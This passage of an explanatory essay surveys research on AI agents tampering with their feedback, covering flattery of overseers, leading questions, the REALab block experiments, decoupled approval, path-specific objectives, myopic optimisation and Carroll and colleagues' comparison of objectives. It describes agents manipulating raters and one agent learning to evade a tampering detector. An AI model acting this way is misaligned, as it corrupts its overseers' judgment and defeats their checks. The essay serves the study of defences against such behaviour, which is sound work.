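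These definitions apply to both people and programs because they depend only on how the agent's actions affect what it learns, but people offer more opportunities for rigging. In an example from Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report, a robot that finds paperclips easier to make than pencils asks its supervisor a leading question that will almost certainly get the answer "paperclips". A sophisticated learner would draw no conclusion from the answer if it could predict that the supervisor would say the same thing whatever they wanted, but it would need to know a lot about how questions affect people.

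### When a person's preferences affect what happens next

Evans and Kasirzadeh argue that direct learning, counterfactual learning and the version of current-reward-function optimization that plans for its own inconsistency all fail for recommenders, because a user's interests directly affect the next state. Removing clicks from the state would avoid the problem, but the recommender could then no longer learn which recommendations had worked.

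They think the remaining version, which ignores its own inconsistency, could work in principle. It would reward the recommender for the engagement that a frozen model of the user predicts, whatever the user clicks on, but that model would be difficult to build.

In Everitt and Hutter's analysis, even this version assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. They mention an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. Such side effects are hard to avoid with human overseers. Suppose a household robot judges every outcome by its owner's present standards, and the owner would buy it a better battery after growing fond of it. The robot could clean more rooms with that battery, so it has a reason to make the owner fond of it, even though fondness no longer affects how it scores a clean room.

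The argument also applies to hardware that does more than one job. If a thermometer controlled the heating as well as supplying the reward, an agent might hold a match under it to change the room's temperature. Evans and Kasirzadeh's objection therefore doesn't show that people differ in kind from devices. But engineers can separate the thermometer's two jobs by installing a second one used only for the reward, which they can't do with an overseer's opinions.

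### Asking about actions the agent didn't take

In ordinary training, an agent gets feedback only on the action it has just taken, so if that action corrupts the feedback, the agent never gets accurate feedback on it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) separates the action taken from the action evaluated. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the answer.

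Suppose an overseer would rate honest work at 1 and flattery at 0, but flattery adds 10 to whatever rating comes next. In ordinary training, flattery gets a rating of 10 and honest work gets 1, so the robot learns to flatter. If the ratings are decoupled and the robot still flatters half the time, the flattery adds 5 on average to the rating of anything the robot asks about. Honest work then gets 6 and flattery gets 5, and the difference stays at 1 however often the robot flatters.

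Uesato and colleagues proved that this works whenever the corruption adds the same amount to every rating. They tested it on REALab, a simulated 3D world that lets an agent interfere with its own feedback. The platform stores each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or carry. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later ones.

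The agent's task was to collect small apples worth 1 each, then open a door and take a large apple worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary training with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
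| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on feedback it could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Policy gradient methods, unlike Q-learning, adjust the agent's policy directly. The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its rate of 6% is a reasonable estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The better decoupled agent disturbed them no more often than that.

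The penalty failed. The detector had worked on another tampering agent, ending 98% of its episodes early. But an agent trained against the detector learned to alternate between the blocks, moving each one a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. A robot that gradually lowers an inspector's standards might escape notice in the same way.

A neural network supplied the approval, so no people took part. *REALab* treats moving a block as equivalent to changing a user's preferences because the agent receives the same feedback in either case. The results therefore can't show that people and blocks respond alike, but they show what kind of influence decoupling can handle.

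If flattery puts the overseer in a good mood that raises every rating equally, decoupling removes flattery's advantage. But influence on people is often more specific. A robot might persuade its overseer that compliments are part of good service, which raises the rating of compliments and nothing else. Uesato and colleagues call actions that improve their own ratings "self-aggrandizing" and acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover them. If the 10 points in the example above went only to flattery, a robot that flattered half the time would average a rating of 5 for flattery and 1 for honest work.

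With this kind of influence, training favours flattery if the robot uses it more than 10% of the time, and honesty otherwise. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling may work in general when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they leave the proof to later work.

To rate a message that a chatbot didn't send, an overseer still has to read it, and reading it may be enough to mislead or persuade them. Asking an overseer to rate a flattering message, for example, exposes them to the flattery, much as sending it would. Physical actions don't have this problem, since an overseer can judge whether a robot arm should knock over a vase without the vase being knocked over.

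### Leaving the person's reaction out of the score

Designers can also ignore part of an action's effect on the reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies this to "delicate" parts of the world, which are hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

An agent with a path-specific objective scores an action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part, Z, developed as it would under some default action. The earlier test for instrumental goals used the same impossible case, and here it is the basis for training.

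In one of their examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path brings a reward of 1 and the short path 10, but someone is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent scores its plans as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. But if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path.

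With the earlier repair robot, the method would score flattery as if the overseer were no more lenient than usual. The expected reward before detection would then stay at 0.695 instead of rising to 0.866, so the robot would have no reason either to flatter or to avoid flattery.

The method doesn't handle faked repairs as easily. A fake repair and an honest one both earn reward by making the overseer believe that the appliance works, so if the designers hold that belief fixed, the robot gets the same score whether or not it repairs anything. They can protect an overseer's general standards this way, but not the overseer's opinion of each piece of work, because the work is supposed to change that opinion. A camera has the same problem, since a tidy room and a picture of one both affect what it records.

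Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulated recommender whose users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate, but allowed the system to win users' loyalty through good recommendations. All three versions of the method reduced the change in preferences with little loss of accuracy, but preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat.

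An agent with no incentive to influence people can still influence them a great deal. The method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that behaviour not aimed at changing it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a system that is easy to manipulate but stable to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure but is unlikely to open through random fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face influences from many directions. But if the posts a user finds most interesting also radicalise them, a recommender designed only to interest the user will still do harm.

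The designers must also estimate what would have happened under the default action. Experiments can measure this directly only for effects over a single time step. For longer effects, the designers need a simulation or further assumptions, and both are probably easier to justify for a circuit than for a person's opinions.

Farquhar and colleagues describe several earlier remedies as special cases of this method. A frozen preference model holds the delicate part at its current value, while counterfactual learning uses the value that part would have had under a safe policy. These remedies therefore also depend on stability, although the papers that proposed them did not acknowledge this.

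### Short horizons and far-sighted approval

An agent that maximises only its next reward has no reason to prepare an overseer for later manipulation. Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulated recommender gave up clicks early in each episode to polarise its users, but a system that maximised only the next click would gain nothing by doing so.

A short horizon usually makes an agent worse at tasks that need planning, but an overseer can do some of the planning for it. The overseer approves or rejects each step according to its expected long-term results, and the agent maximises only the immediate approval. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind named this combination "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA).

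The two agents in the table that received approval for their actions worked on this principle, and they tampered far less than the ordinary agent. Uesato and colleagues observed that such an agent collected apples as intended until it came close to the blocks. It then picked up the blocks, because this raised its feedback at once, but it never went out of its way to reach them.

A short horizon is less reassuring with human overseers, because an AI that talks to them is always within reach of what it could tamper with. A single answer can flatter or mislead the person who is about to rate it. A short horizon may stop an AI from spending weeks winning someone over, but it doesn't remove the reward for a compliment that works immediately.

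A short horizon can encourage some kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that can show clickbait, which gets more engagement now but makes users distrust later recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon can learn that clickbait reduces engagement overall. They cite this problem as one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

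A far-sighted overseer could solve the problem by marking clickbait down straight away. Uesato and colleagues assume that the overseer understands the environment well enough to do this. To prevent manipulation, overseers would also have to foresee how a compliment today will affect their judgment next month, and they may not be good at that.

### Eight ways to choose a standard

All these methods need some account of whose preferences the AI should serve when preferences change. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, using dynamic-reward Markov decision processes like the one for Bob and the conspiracy theories:

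| Objective | What it asks the AI to maximise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step's value by the person's standard at that moment | Often rewards changing the person |
| Final reward | Everything by the person's last standard | Ignores any objections the person had earlier |
| Initial reward | Everything by the person's first standard | Can lock that standard in, or still reward some influence |
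| Natural shifts | Value by the standards the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their standards, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but without altering how the person's standards develop | Often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Only the next step, by the current standard | Rewards influence that works immediately, and limits what the AI can do |
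| Privileged reward | Everything by one standard the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose the standard, and serving it can still reward influence |
| Unambiguous improvement | A policy that every reachable standard rates at least as highly as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on | Often leaves only inaction |

Several of these objectives correspond to methods already in use or to remedies described above. RLHF for language models resembles the final-reward objective, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. With this objective, the AI would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist even if it could act for only one step. The natural-shifts objective is close to a path-specific objective with a default policy.

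Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their very small examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. On the other hand, they assume that the AI knows all of a person's possible standards and how its actions affect them. Real systems would have to learn both, so they would face the same choice with less information.

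Engineers can make the choice easily for a pressure gauge, and nearly as easily for a factory inspector, because they can use the privileged objective and check both the gauge and the inspector against known cases. The comparison is discouraging mainly for systems such as therapy chatbots and recommenders, where a person's own changing standards help determine what counts as success.

Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic even about these, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a general theory of whose preferences count. The most cautious objective requires a policy to be acceptable under all of a person's possible standards. If only doing nothing meets that requirement, they conclude, designers should consider whether to build the system at all.
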